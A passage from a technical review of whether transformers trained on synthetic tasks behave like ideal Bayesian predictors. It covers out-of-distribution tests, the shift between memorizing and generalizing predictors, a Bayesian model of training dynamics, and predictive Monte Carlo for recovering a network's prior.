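### Choosing a distance

The KL divergence from the ideal next-token forecast to the network's is the natural distance to use, because training on log loss reduces it. It is not symmetric, so in the coin example it is 0.105 bits in this direction and 0.116 bits in the other. The two values can differ much more when one predictor gives a token almost no probability and the other gives it a high one. Aswadi and colleagues average the two directions, then average the result over all positions in the sequence.

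Comparing entire posteriors is harder. Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, trained transformers that read a dataset and output samples of a statistical model's hidden quantities, such as the coefficients of a regression. As a reference they used the exact posterior where one was available and otherwise samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower standard method. They measured the difference between the two sets of samples in three ways:

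- Classifier test: train a classifier to tell the network's samples from the reference samples. A score of 0.5 means that it can only guess, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly.
- Maximum mean discrepancy: find the largest difference between the two sets' averages over a family of smooth functions.
- Wasserstein-2 distance: calculate how far one set of samples would have to move to match the other.

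These measures can disagree. In factor analysis, which explains many measurements by a few hidden factors, Reuter and colleagues compared the transformer with four variational methods, which fit a simpler distribution to the posterior. On 17 real datasets, the transformer did better than the best variational method on the classifier test (0.751 against 0.902, where lower is better) and had a smaller maximum mean discrepancy. But its Wasserstein distance was larger than that of all four variational methods, at 0.583 against 0.251 for the best. Reuter and colleagues suspect numerical problems in the Wasserstein calculation.

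A distance can also fail to distinguish good approximations from bad ones. For models that divide data into several clusters, the variational methods all scored between 0.985 and 0.995 on the classifier test with synthetic data, too close to the maximum to rank them reliably. With 20 or 50 hidden quantities, the transformer and the other methods were at about the same distance from the reference, and Reuter and colleagues suspect that the distances work poorly in so many dimensions. An analyst can guard against this by first checking that a distance separates approximations known to differ in quality.

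### Tests outside the training distribution

Many different mechanisms can give nearly the same forecasts on typical sequences. Unusual sequences are more informative tests, because the ideal predictor keeps its training prior and makes specific mistakes when that prior is wrong. Training puts little or no pressure on a network to make the same mistakes, so if a network makes them anyway, that is evidence for the Bayesian account that a low average loss cannot provide.

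Feder and Urbanke worked out from the ideal predictor how a network should behave in four tests. Two of them changed the source. For the first, they used networks trained on pairs with a fixed code and randomly relabelled the 64 tokens in each test sequence, without any signal to the predictors. The ideal predictor still applies the old code and tries to fit two independent chains. Some regret therefore remains however long the sequence gets:

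R = H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V)

U and V are the two values that the old code assigns to the present token, U′ and V′ are those for the next token, and H is the remaining uncertainty given the present values. For one setting of the source, the formula gives 2.237 bits per token. After 1,024 tokens, the ideal predictor's regret was 2.299 bits and the two-layer transformer's was 2.309, both below the roughly 2.9 bits that guessing uniformly among the 64 tokens would have given.

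The network's forecasts took time to approach the ideal predictor's. After 32 tokens of another relabelled source, the network's regret was 0.320 bits above the ideal predictor's, while the KL divergence between their forecasts was only 0.080 bits. In training conditions these two numbers would be equal on average. Outside those conditions an analyst needs both, because two predictors can have equal regret and still give different forecasts.

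In the other change of source, Feder and Urbanke replaced the transition table for one or both values in the pair after 256 tokens. The ideal predictor treats the two values separately, so two new tables should add exactly twice as much regret as one. After 1,024 tokens, one new table had added about 0.173 bits to the transformer's regret, which predicts 0.345 bits for two, and the measured figure was 0.350. This doubling supports only the claim that the network had learned to separate the two values, because any predictor that handles them separately and in the same way would show it. Total regret is a stricter comparison, and with two new tables it was 0.416 bits for the transformer and 0.417 for the ideal predictor.

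The remaining tests kept the training source but looked at particular predictions. When a token appears for the first time, the sequence has no examples of what follows it. In the shared-base source, the ideal predictor can still estimate the shared token frequencies from the other tokens. In one setting, after 64 tokens, this let it do 0.799 bits better than a uniform guess, and the eight-layer transformer did 0.793 bits better. In the uniform-base source, where other contexts give no such help, the transformer's forecast was almost uniform. A simpler predictor that only counts tokens was within 0.01 bits of the ideal after four tokens. After 64 tokens of the most uneven source, it was 0.211 bits worse than the ideal, while the transformer was 0.012 bits worse.

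The last test measured how much token order helps a predictor, which can use it to copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the same token. Feder and Urbanke trained a second network on the same sequences with the tokens shuffled, so that it could learn frequencies but not order. In one shared-base setting after 64 tokens, the network trained on ordered sequences had a loss 0.263 bits lower than the one trained on shuffled sequences, and the corresponding difference between two Bayesian predictors was 0.262 bits. When order carried no information, looking for patterns slightly increased the loss of both the network and the ideal predictor.

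In the same study, one network clearly departed from the ideal. It was trained on coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, and was almost perfect on average in those conditions. Feder and Urbanke also tested it on a coin with a bias of 0.4. The ideal predictor becomes certain that the bias is 0.2, which leaves a regret of 0.151 bits after 256 tosses, while the network's regret was 0.130 bits. When the coin's bias changed from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 tosses, the network's regret was at one point 0.174 bits below the ideal predictor's. Although the network did better here, the ideal predictor no longer explained its forecasts.

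A likely reason is that each training coin was extremely unlikely to produce about 102 heads in 256 tosses, so such histories had almost no effect on training. Training with the uniform prior did include histories like these, and that network's regret stayed within 0.009 bits of its own ideal predictor's.

Unusual sequences can also reveal that a network uses only part of the available evidence. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained a transformer on sequences of five-dimensional vectors in which a hidden matrix turns each vector into the next. Segments from several such systems alternate, and a label at the start of each segment identifies its system. On uninterrupted sequences from a single system, the network's early predictions were about as accurate as the optimal predictor's.

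When a label reappears, the network has to resume the earlier system. It could identify that system from the label or from the first vector that follows. Both methods usually work from the second prediction on. To tell them apart, Daniels and colleagues put the wrong label before a resumed segment. The first prediction went wrong, but later ones barely changed, so the network was using the label only to predict the first vector.

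Daniels and colleagues then made all the systems pass through the same vector at the point of resumption, leaving the label as the only clue to which system was correct. With two systems, the typical squared error of the second prediction rose from about 0.01 to about 1. Errors stayed high even after a further vector had made the correct system identifiable. The researchers conclude that the network is not Bayes-optimal, since the ideal predictor would have used the label.

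A network's departure from the ideal can itself have a Bayesian description. In *Universal priors*, Cannella, Teh and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on a problem from empirical Bayes, where the prior has to be estimated from the data. Suppose an insurer knows how many claims each of 512 customers made last year and wants to estimate each customer's underlying rate. The rates come from an unknown distribution, which the other customers' counts help to reveal. The transformers were trained on artificial batches, each with its own distribution of rates. Regret here means the extra squared error compared with an estimator that is given the true distribution.

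To check the networks against an exact answer, they also trained some on just two, five or ten possible distributions, for which they could compute the ideal estimates. The distance between the transformer's estimates and the ideal ones was small compared with the ideal estimator's own regret. They then gave the networks longer inputs than they had seen in training. The best description of the results was a fractional posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power α below 1 and so discounts the evidence:

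posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^α, with α = training length / test length

Suppose a predictor built for ten coin tosses receives 20, of which 12 are heads. The ordinary posterior odds for the 0.8 coin over the 0.2 coin are 4⁴, or 256 to 1. Discounting with α = 1/2 reduces them to 16 to 1, the same as after six heads in ten tosses, and lowers the predicted probability of heads from 0.798 to 0.765.

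Cannella and colleagues derive this behaviour from the design of their transformer, which has no information about position and computes each output only from that item's count and the proportions of the different counts in the input. Duplicating the entire input leaves the proportions and the estimates unchanged, so a network trained on 512 counts treats 1,024 as if they were only 512 counts' worth of evidence. For each combination of training and test length, they compared the network's estimates with those computed for many values of α, and the closest match was at about the predicted value. The theory also implies that longer inputs eventually stop reducing regret, and the measured regret did level off in some tests. The derivation does not apply directly to language models, which use the positions of tokens and process each token using only those before it.

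## Explaining which ideal predictor a network comes to follow

A network trained on a limited set of tasks may follow either the memorizing predictor or the generalizing predictor, depending partly on the number of tasks and the length of training.

### Two ideal predictors for the same training data

Suppose a program picks two coin biases at random between 0 and 1, gets 0.2 and 0.8, and generates every training sequence with one of those coins. The memorizing predictor's prior covers just the two coins, while the generalizing predictor's prior is the uniform distribution from which the program picked them. After six heads in ten tosses, the memorizing predictor gives the next toss a 0.765 probability of heads and the generalizing predictor gives it 0.583, as in the earlier example. The memorizing forecast has the lower expected loss if the sequence came from one of the two training coins,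 but the generalizing forecast is better if it came from a new coin with a bias of 0.6.

The training data never include the new coin, so the memorizing predictor has the lowest training loss. The same holds for any finite set of tasks, although its advantage shrinks as the set grows and fills the range of possible biases. Training should therefore push a network towards the memorizing predictor, but networks often come close to the generalizing predictor instead, which leaves them with a higher training loss than the memorizing predictor would have.

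### The task-diversity threshold

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) measured when this happens in linear regression. Each task was a list of eight weights drawn from a normal distribution. A sequence contained up to 16 examples from one task, each with eight inputs and an output equal to the weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. The network was trained with squared error to predict each output from its inputs and the examples before it.

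With M training tasks, the memorizing predictor averages the M lists of weights. Task i counts in proportion to exp(−E_i / 2σ²), where E_i is the task's total squared error on the examples so far and σ² is the noise variance. The noise variance was 0.25, so a task counts e^(−2), or about 14%, as much as one whose total squared error is smaller by 1. The generalizing predictor is ridge regression, which does not use the list of training tasks.

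Raventós and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on 128 million sequences each and varied the number of tasks. With up to 64 tasks, the networks matched the memorizing predictor, doing well on training tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, their predictions moved towards those of ridge regression, and did so at a much smaller number of tasks than the memorizing predictor's.

If a network has only trained for too short a time, more training should bring it closer to the memorizing predictor. Raventós and colleagues tested this by increasing the number of sequences while keeping the tasks the same. The extra sequences moved networks trained on 1,024 to 16,384 tasks away from ridge regression, but moved those trained on 32,768 or more tasks closer to it. The researchers call this turning point the task-diversity threshold.

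The threshold depended on the network as well as the data. A smaller, four-layer network had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and training it four times as long did not change this. Making the small network deeper or wider raised the threshold, and shrinking the weights more strongly during training lowered it in the larger network. The threshold only about doubled each time the number of inputs doubled, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

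Raventós and colleagues tested whether the networks had memorized the training tasks imprecisely. They blurred the memorizing predictor's prior by replacing each training task with a small cloud of similar tasks, and they chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. The networks still did better on new tasks than this blurred predictor.

Uncertainty about the training tasks is not a sufficient explanation either. An ideal learner that knew only the distribution of tasks would also start by generalizing, then switch to memorizing once it had identified the training tasks. But with 32,768 tasks, the larger network had seen about 3,900 sequences per task, far more than such a learner would need to estimate a task's eight weights.

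### Generalization that appears and then fades

A network can also follow one predictor early in training and the other later. In the same regression problem, the network's error on new tasks sometimes falls towards that of ridge regression, then rises as the network specializes in its training tasks. Researchers call this transient generalization and have also seen it in classification and in sequences from Markov chains.

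In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tracked which predictor two-layer transformers followed during training. Networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended near the memorizing predictor, those trained on 362 or more ended near ridge regression, and those trained on 182 or 256 ended in between. With 16 to 128 tasks, the networks clearly approached ridge regression first and then moved toward the memorizing predictor.

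To trace how the networks changed during training, the researchers recorded every network's predictions on the same 512 sequences at many points. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these predictions varied most. The calculation included neither ideal predictor, yet the second direction ran roughly between the two. Networks trained on few tasks went straight towards the memorizing predictor, while those trained on more tasks bent towards ridge regression on the way. The two main directions accounted for only 27.5% of the variation, so they leave out much of how the predictions changed.

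Raventós and colleagues had also measured when their small network came closest to ridge regression before moving away from it. This time grew roughly as M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks made it about 1.9 times as long. Above 1,024 tasks, the network instead kept approaching ridge regression until training ended. An explanation therefore has to account for why generalization comes first, why it fades, and why it fades later or not at all when there are many tasks.

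### A Bayesian model of training

Wurgaft and colleagues propose that training itself resembles Bayesian inference, with the two predictors as the hypotheses. They tested the idea in three settings.

| Setting | What the network predicts | Memorizing predictor | Generalizing predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | The colour of the next ball | Averages the training urns, weighted by how likely each was to produce the balls so far | Counts each colour and adds 1 |
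| Linear regression | The next output | Averages the training tasks, weighted by how well each fits the examples | Ridge regression |
| Classification | The label of a noisy item, another noisy copy of which appears earlier with its label | Compares the item with those in the training set and ignores the sequence | Compares the item with those in the sequence and copies the label of the best match |

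To place a network between the two predictors, they calculate a relative distance. If d is a measure of distance between two sets of predictions, h the network, M the memorizing predictor and G the generalizing one, then

r = [d(h, G) − d(h, M)] / d(G, M), and relative distance = (r + 1)/2

The relative distance is 0 for a network identical to G and 1 for one identical to M. For example, if the predictors are 0.4 apart and the network is 0.3 from G and 0.1 from M, then r is 0.5 and the relative distance is 0.75. The measure works well only if the network lies roughly between the two predictors. A network equally far from both scores 0.5 even if it resembles neither, so Wurgaft and colleagues also report the separate distances.

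In all three settings, networks trained on few tasks behaved like M and networks trained on many tasks behaved like G. Networks trained on an intermediate number of tasks moved from G towards M as training continued. The same shift appears in the priors that researchers recover from sequences generated by trained networks.

The model expresses this shift as a change in the odds of M against G. Let S be the training data, N the number of training steps and D the number of tasks.

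1. Write Bayes' rule for the odds, using natural logarithms: ln[P(M | S) / P(G | S)] = ln[P(S | M) / P(S | G)] + ln[P(M) / P(G)].
2. Replace the likelihoods with losses. A predictor with average loss L gives n sequences a log probability of −nL. The likelihood term is therefore n × ΔL, where ΔL is G's average loss minus M's. It is positive because M fits the training tasks better.
3. Discount the evidence. A network learns less from each sequence than an ideal learner would. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that its loss approaches its final value as A/N^α, a pattern common in neural networks, with α between 0 and 1. Adding up A/n^α over N steps gives a quantity that grows as N^(1−α), so they replace n with γN^(1−α), where γ is a constant.
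4. Give simpler predictors a higher prior. The prior probability of a predictor is proportional to 2^(−K^β). K is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, and β adjusts how strongly complexity counts. The prior log-odds are then −ΔK^β, shorthand for −ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β).

Together these steps give the log-odds

η = γN^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK^β

The predicted output is a weighted average of the two predictors' outputs. M has the weight 1/(1 + e^(−η)) and G has the rest.

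The third step is the least rigorous. The constant γ in the derivation includes the predictor's average loss, which differs between predictors and changes with the number of tasks, but Wurgaft and colleagues fit a single value of γ for all the networks in a given setting.

M's program has to contain a table of the training tasks, so it gets longer as tasks are added, while G's program stays the same. The complexity term therefore favours G at the start of training when there are many tasks. The loss term favours M, and grows with training until it outweighs the complexity term. That moment comes when η is zero, at

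N* = [ΔK^β / (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

With illustrative values of γ = 1, α = 0.5, a loss difference of 0.02 and a complexity term of 10, the crossover is at (10/0.02)² = 250,000 steps. The weight on M is about 5% at 125,000 steps, 50% at 250,000 and 98% at 500,000. Doubling the complexity term moves the crossover to 1,000,000 steps. Adding tasks also shrinks the loss difference, because M and G become more alike. If the loss difference halves while the complexity term doubles, the crossover moves to 4,000,000 steps.

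A learner that made full use of every step would have α = 0, and the first of these crossovers would come after only 500 steps. The discount on evidence therefore explains much of why generalization can last so long. With enough tasks, the crossover comes later than any practical training run, so the result looks like a threshold in the number of tasks.

### How well the model fits

Wurgaft and colleagues trained 11 networks for each version of a setting, with between 4 and 4,096 tasks, and compared each network with the model at many points in training. They fitted α, β and γ to the networks' predictions on 80% of the combinations of number of tasks and training time, and tested the model on the rest. Across 72 comparisons, the mean R² was 0.97 in linear regression, the mean agreement was 0.92 in classification, and the mean rank correlation was 0.97 for balls and urns. The model's weight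 on M also correlated at 0.98 or higher with the measured relative distance in every setting, although the fit did not use that distance.

The formula uses only three parameters. Fitting the weight on M separately for each combination, as earlier researchers had done, could take more than 900 parameters per comparison and would not predict any new combination. Dropping any of the three parameters made the fit worse. However, Wurgaft and colleagues tested only reduced versions of their own formula, so the fit is weaker evidence against other formulas with a similar shape.

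The model also correctly predicted that the relative distance would follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against N^(1−α) and change fastest near the crossover. It predicted that the crossover time would grow faster than the number of tasks, too. To check this in the balls-and-urns setting, the researchers trained networks on up to 128 tasks for 100,000 steps, on 256 tasks for 2 million steps, and on 512 tasks for 10 million. The crossover time did grow faster, but with 256 and 512 tasks the networks moved towards memorization more slowly than predicted.

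The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, also mattered. At a constant rate, networks often stopped moving toward the memorizing predictor before they reached it, and the model rules out stopping early. Gradually lowering the rate brought networks closer to the predicted path, but not reliably. In linear regression, it helped when the rate rose to its full value over the first 500 steps of training, but not when the rise took 5,000.

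Larger networks memorized more, and the model represents this with a smaller β. The fitted β fell exponentially as one part of the network became wider. This agrees with Raventós and colleagues' finding that small networks need fewer tasks to generalize. The dependence on width also means that the prior must be fitted separately for each network.

### Other routes to a trade-off between loss and complexity

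Carroll and colleagues reached a similar formula from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of Bayesian inference for models, such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights give the same behaviour. Instead of comparing two predictors as programs, they compare two regions of a network's possible weights. Their measure of complexity is the local learning coefficient λ, a kind of effective number of parameters. It is low where many nearby settings of the weights work about equally well. After n samples, the log-odds of the memorizing region against the ridge region are approximately

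n × (ridge loss − memorizing loss) − (memorizing λ − ridge λ) × ln n

The evidence grows in proportion to n, while the complexity penalty grows only as ln n, so the simpler ridge solution is favored at first but not later. With a loss difference of 0.02 and a complexity difference of 10, the switch comes after about 4,200 samples. Doubling the complexity difference delays it to about 9,100. In the illustration of Wurgaft's formula with α = 0.5, doubling the complexity term made the switch come four times as late, because the network's use of evidence slows down.

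The theory describes Bayesian inference over weights, whereas engineers train networks by making small adjustments that reduce the loss. Carroll and colleagues therefore use the formula only as a qualitative guide. To test it, they estimated λ for trained networks by sampling nearby weights and measuring how much the loss rose on average. Among networks that memorized, λ increased with the number of training tasks, and it passed the value for ridge regression at about the number of tasks where transient generalization began. Above 32 tasks, however, the estimate stopped rising, which they had not expected from the theory. They suggest that the networks may have approximated the memorizing predictor incompletely.

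In-context learning also shows a preference for simplicity. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty et al., 2024) connects the training loss to prequential coding, a data compression method that encodes each token using a forecast based on the tokens before it. The total log loss is the length of the compressed message. That length includes the bits needed to encode random variation in the data and the extra bits used while the predictor is still learning the pattern, so reducing it favours predictors that find simple explanations of the sequence.

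Under a uniform prior over a coin's bias, a particular sequence of flips with six heads and four tails has probability 1/2,310, so encoding it takes 11.2 bits. If the bias were known to be 0.6, the value that fits the sequence best, encoding it would take 9.7 bits. The other 1.5 bits are needed because the bias isn't known in advance.

Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, trained transformers on Markov chains and regression problems of different complexity. The networks identified the appropriate level of complexity even when the examples were compatible with both simple and complex hypotheses. Ordinary Bayesian inference does this without any explicit preference for simplicity, because a flexible hypothesis spreads its probability over more possible data. For example, a particular sequence of six heads and four tails has probability 1/1,024 if the coin is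 fair, but 1/2,310 if its bias is unknown and all biases are equally likely beforehand. The sequence therefore favours the fair coin by more than 2 to 1. A sequence of eight heads and two tails favours the unknown bias by about 2 to 1.

This automatic penalty cannot explain why a network generalizes during training. In the model of Wurgaft and colleagues, M and G are both complete predictors, and M's table of tasks is already correct. The training data therefore favour M from the start, so only the prior over predictors can favour G.

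### Whether generalization can last

The two Bayesian formulas imply that a network will eventually memorize as long as memorizing has a lower loss, whereas Raventós and colleagues concluded that networks above the threshold keep approaching ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute that conclusion. In their own regression networks with 256 and 512 tasks, predictions moved closer to both ideal predictors during training but approached the memorizing one faster, which the distance from ridge regression alone would not show. They infer that the networks would eventually turn away from ridge regression, but the training runs they cite lasted only 100,000 steps.

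Carroll and colleagues did not determine why their networks stayed near ridge regression when trained on many tasks. They suggested possible reasons, including limited capacity and insufficient training.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, give evidence for both a limit on capacity and a race between mechanisms. They trained two-layer transformers on a limited number of ten-state Markov chains. A network could either memorize or generalize, and could use the frequencies of either single states or pairs of neighbouring states, which gives four ideal predictors. All the networks started near the generalizing predictor that uses single states. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains then memorized, while the others abruptly switched to the generalizing predictor that uses pairs.

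With close to 94 chains, chance determined whether a network switched to the pair predictor. Of 64 networks trained from different random starting weights, some switched early and others had not switched after 50,000 steps. Gibson and colleagues explain this as a race between two mechanisms, in which the first to make useful predictions gains more influence over the output, which slows the learning of the other.

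They tested the explanation by altering training. Slowing only the mechanism that generalizes from pairs roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorization by giving the network the identity of the current chain raised the threshold tenfold.

The effect of the first intervention is hard for the Bayesian model to explain. The intervention changed the size of some weight adjustments but not the network's structure, the data or the losses of the ideal predictors, so the loss difference and the estimated complexity also stayed the same. The model can match the new threshold only if the researcher fits new values for α, β or γ, and these values would not explain why the threshold moved.

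Above the 94-chain threshold, networks generalized first and memorized later, but the more chains there were, the longer they took to outperform the generalizing predictor on the training data. Gibson and colleagues fitted a curve to this delay, and the curve rose without limit as the number of chains approached about 7,000. They also extrapolated from the share of chains that networks memorized, which gave a threshold of about 5,000. They propose that above this second threshold, networks cannot store and retrieve the chains and will generalize however long they train. In a simplified network built to memorize, removing one layer from the part that turns a stored task into a forecast lowered the corresponding threshold about tenfold.

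The second threshold is an extrapolation, since no finite experiment can show that a network will never memorize. If the threshold exists, it supports Raventós and colleagues' claim that generalization can be permanent, and it adds a reason missing from the simple Bayesian formula: the network may be unable to represent the predictor with the lowest loss.

### Is the generalizing solution "non-Bayesian"?

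Raventós and colleagues called networks above the threshold non-Bayesian, meaning that the networks depart from the ideal predictor for their training tasks. They concluded that Bayesian inference on the training distribution cannot fully explain these networks. Ridge regression is still Bayesian in the sense that it is the ideal predictor for tasks drawn from a normal distribution.

Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the useful question is under what assumptions a network is Bayesian. If the learner starts with a preference for simple predictors and gains evidence slowly, it should generalize first, even if that means a higher training loss. Both sides accept that the networks fail to reach the lowest possible training loss, but they disagree about whether the explanation should include a prior over predictors.

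The reply works only if the prior is more than a restatement of the behaviour. Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimated it by file compression. They wrote each predictor as a short Python program, added any table of tasks it needed, compressed the result with four standard programs and used the size of the smallest file. The estimate does not depend on how the networks behave, and it correctly increases for the memorizing predictor as the number of tasks grows.

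But the size of a compressed program may be a poor guide to what a transformer finds easy to learn. In three classification experiments with 16-dimensional items, networks trained on few tasks memorized, even though the memorizing and generalizing predictors had similar losses and their code compressed to similar sizes. To fit these cases, the researchers multiplied the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five. They also fitted the exponent β, without which the penalty for complexity was far too strong. Part of the prior is therefore fitted to the behaviour it is meant to explain, which leaves it open to the general criticism that Bayesian modellers choose priors to fit the data.

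Another weakness is that the model considers only two predictors, M and G, and a network may resemble neither early in training. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore applied the model only after a mixture of the two had begun to describe the network well. They think adding the four predictors for Markov chains would be straightforward.

The mixture describes training as Bayesian inference, but its account of in-context learning is only partly Bayesian, because the weights on M and G depend on training and do not change with the sequence at hand. If a Bayesian learner is unsure whether a program uses only the 0.2 and 0.8 coins or draws every bias uniformly, six heads in ten tosses should move its odds towards the uniform prior by a factor of almost 2. The mixture would keep the same weights. As a result, it can give slightly different probabilities to sequences that differ only in the order of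 the tosses, which no prior over biases allows. With equal weights on the two priors, it gives heads-heads-tails a probability of 0.08169 and heads-tails-heads 0.08167.

### Generalization as unfinished memorization

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) explains the same pattern without two competing predictors. It writes the memorizing predictor for linear regression as a sum of terms, from simple to complicated. The simplest term applies the average training task to the new input. The next important term, of degree three, multiplies each example's output by its inputs and adds the products, which gives a rough estimate of the task. If there is one input whose square averages 1, and the true weight is 3, the average product of input and output is 3. This estimate works for new tasks as well as old ones, and is close to ridge regression when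 the sequence has many examples.

More complicated terms depend on finer statistics of the training tasks, such as whether they are skewed to one side. A normal distribution is fully described by its mean and spread, so when the tasks are sampled from one, these finer features arise only by chance. The generalizing predictor is therefore approximately the memorizing predictor without its complicated terms.

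Turnbull and Simon studied kernel regression, a method that predicts from fixed measures of similarity between examples. They showed that as the training data grow, it learns the simple terms first. It starts with the average task, then generalizes, and finally memorizes. On this account, a network that generalizes has underfitted its training data. They derived this order from the method and the data, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues fitted theirs to training curves.

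The explanation predicts that the shape of the set of tasks matters more than its size. Turnbull and Simon tested this with four tasks of three weights each, chosen to average zero and to spread equally in all directions. A simple network with fixed internal features began to generalize after about a million sequences. It generalized almost perfectly once it learned the degree-three term, and it still had not memorized the tasks after a billion sequences.

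They then trained 12-layer transformers on sets of 256 tasks that differed mainly in their kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. Every transformer approached ridge regression first. Those trained on ordinary random tasks memorized first, and reducing the kurtosis to 30% of its usual value delayed memorization. Removing it completely kept the transformers generalizing throughout training.

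This result is hard to explain if complexity is measured by compressed file size. A table of 256 tasks with reduced kurtosis should compress to about the same size as one with no kurtosis, so the complexity term would barely change. Turnbull and Simon also report that small differences between the memorizing predictors do not explain the delay. A Bayesian model might still explain the result if its measure of complexity reflected how hard each term is for the network to learn.

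Their analysis covers only linear regression with normally distributed inputs. A useful test of a wider analysis would be Raventós and colleagues' finding that networks trained on many tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal one, also learned the ideal predictor for the full distribution. That predictor differs from ridge regression and depends on the tails, so a network that had learned only the terms up to degree three could not match it. A wider analysis would have to explain why networks learn the complicated terms shared by all such tasks before those specific to the training set.

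## Finding out what prior a network has acquired

In the comparisons so far, the analyst wrote down predictors, such as the memorizing and generalizing predictors, and measured which of them a network's forecasts resembled. A close match does not show that the network has that predictor's prior, because a different prior may lead to the same forecasts. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to recover the prior from the network's own output.

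### Different priors with the same predictions

Aswadi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a regression with two weights. The only example so far has inputs (1, 1) and output 1, so the weights must add up to about 1. A Gaussian prior favours small weights, and its posterior is a single hump centred on (0.5, 0.5). A spike-and-slab prior gives each weight a good chance of being zero or nearly zero, and otherwise allows a wide range of values. Its posterior has one hump where the first weight is near 1 and the second near 0, and another where the values are swapped. The average of the two humps is also (0.5, 0.5).

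Both posteriors therefore predict 0 on average for the new input (1, −1), but the output will probably be near 0 under the Gaussian prior and near 1 or −1 under the spike-and-slab prior. Many regression studies, including that of Raventós and colleagues, compare only mean predictions, so they would miss this difference.

Comparing whole forecast distributions would settle this case but not every case. Suppose a coin has landed heads 5 times in 32 tosses. Under a uniform prior on the probability of heads θ, the ideal posterior is Beta(6, 28), which is proportional to θ^5 × (1 − θ)^27. The forecast for heads on the next toss is its mean, 6/34 or about 0.176. A predictor whose prior put all its weight on θ = 6/34 would give the same forecast. The two forecasts differ only after more tosses. If the next toss is heads, the first rises to 7/35, or 0.2, and the second stays the same. A single forecast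 therefore doesn't determine a predictor's prior, but by de Finetti's theorem, an exchangeable predictor's forecasts for all possible sequences do.

### Predictive Monte Carlo

Aswadi and colleagues recover the prior with predictive Monte Carlo, a technique that Fortini and Petrone introduced in statistics. It uses only the network's forecasts.

1. Choose a prompt. An empty prompt leads to the network's prior, and a prompt with data leads to its posterior given those data.
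2. Draw the next token at random from the network's forecast, add it to the sequence, and repeat until the sequence is long.
3. Compute the latent quantity from the completed sequence, including the prompt. For a coin, this is the fraction of heads.
4. Return to the same prompt and repeat the process many times. The spread of the computed values approximates the prior or the posterior.

For the coin test, they trained a small transformer on coins whose biases were drawn from a uniform prior, gave it the 32 tosses above, and generated 1,000 continuations of 450 tosses each. The fractions of heads closely followed Beta(6, 28). With an empty prompt, the fractions closely followed the uniform prior.

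The method works because each simulated toss changes the forecasts for later ones. If the first simulated toss is heads, the ideal forecast rises from 0.176 to 0.2, making more heads likely. If it is tails, the forecast falls to 0.171. After several hundred tosses the forecast barely moves, so each continuation has settled on its own value for the bias. For a Bayesian predictor, these values follow the posterior distribution exactly if the continuations are infinitely long. A predictor that was certain the bias was 0.176 would also produce varied fractions of heads, but only by chance over 450 tosses, with a standard deviation of about 0.017. The standard deviation of Beta(6, 28) is 0.064, so the histogram easily separates the two predictors, even though they give the same forecast for the next toss.

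For urns, the latent quantity is the frequency of each colour in the completed sequence, and for Markov chains it is the table of observed moves between states. Regression needs an extra step because the network predicts outputs but does not generate inputs. The researcher draws each new input at random and samples an output from the network's forecast, then fits the regression weights to the whole sequence by least squares. The regression networks in earlier studies produced a single number, not a distribution to sample from, so Aswadi and colleagues trained theirs to give probabilities for 256 ranges of output.

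They then trained networks on a limited number of tasks in each family and compared the recovered distributions with the exact memorizing and generalizing ones.

| Problem | Training tasks | Recovered prior | Recovered posterior, prompt from a training task | Recovered posterior, prompt from a new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | 8 | Matches the training tasks | Matches the memorizing posterior | Similar result |
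| Markov chain | 4 | Matches the training tasks | Matches the memorizing posterior, less clearly | Similar result |
| Linear regression | 8 | Matches the training tasks | Matches the memorizing posterior | Matches neither posterior |

As the number of training tasks grew, the recovered posterior moved from the memorizing posterior to the generalizing one in all three families, so the task-diversity threshold shows up even without measuring predictions. At an intermediate number of tasks, the recovered posterior approached the generalizing posterior first and the memorizing one later in training. For the urns, with prompts of 16 draws, the shift appeared in the recovered posterior but not in the predictions, which is the strongest reason here to look beyond predictions. The recovered prior was less useful with many tasks, because a large sample of tasks looks much like the distribution it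 came from.

### When the recovered distribution may not be a posterior

Aswadi and colleagues do not know why the regression network matched neither posterior on new tasks. The network may actually differ from both, or the method may have failed, in which case the recovered values are not samples from any posterior.

The method requires the network's forecasts to converge as a continuation gets longer. Exchangeability guarantees this, and so does the weaker martingale property, under which the forecast after the next toss, averaged using the predictor's own probabilities for that toss, equals the present forecast. The ideal coin predictor satisfies it, since 6/34 × 7/35 + 28/34 × 6/35 = 6/34. Statisticians have shown that forecasts still converge if this average drifts somewhat, provided the drift fades fast enough. Aswadi and colleagues know of no such relaxed conditions for Markov chains,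 so there the method requires exact Markov exchangeability and a chain that returns to every state infinitely often.

They did not verify any of these conditions for their networks. They argue that agreement with a known answer is enough to validate a result. That argument covers the coin test and the prompts from training tasks, but not the regression prompts that matched nothing. Verification is hard even for a well-studied network. According to their review, tests have shown that TabPFN, the network that predicts missing values in tables, violates the martingale property and departs from one of the weaker conditions. Yet the posteriors recovered from it had uncertainty ranges that contained the truth about as often as they should. A test of another weak condition needed so much simulation that it was inconclusive.

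### Predicting life spans and film grosses

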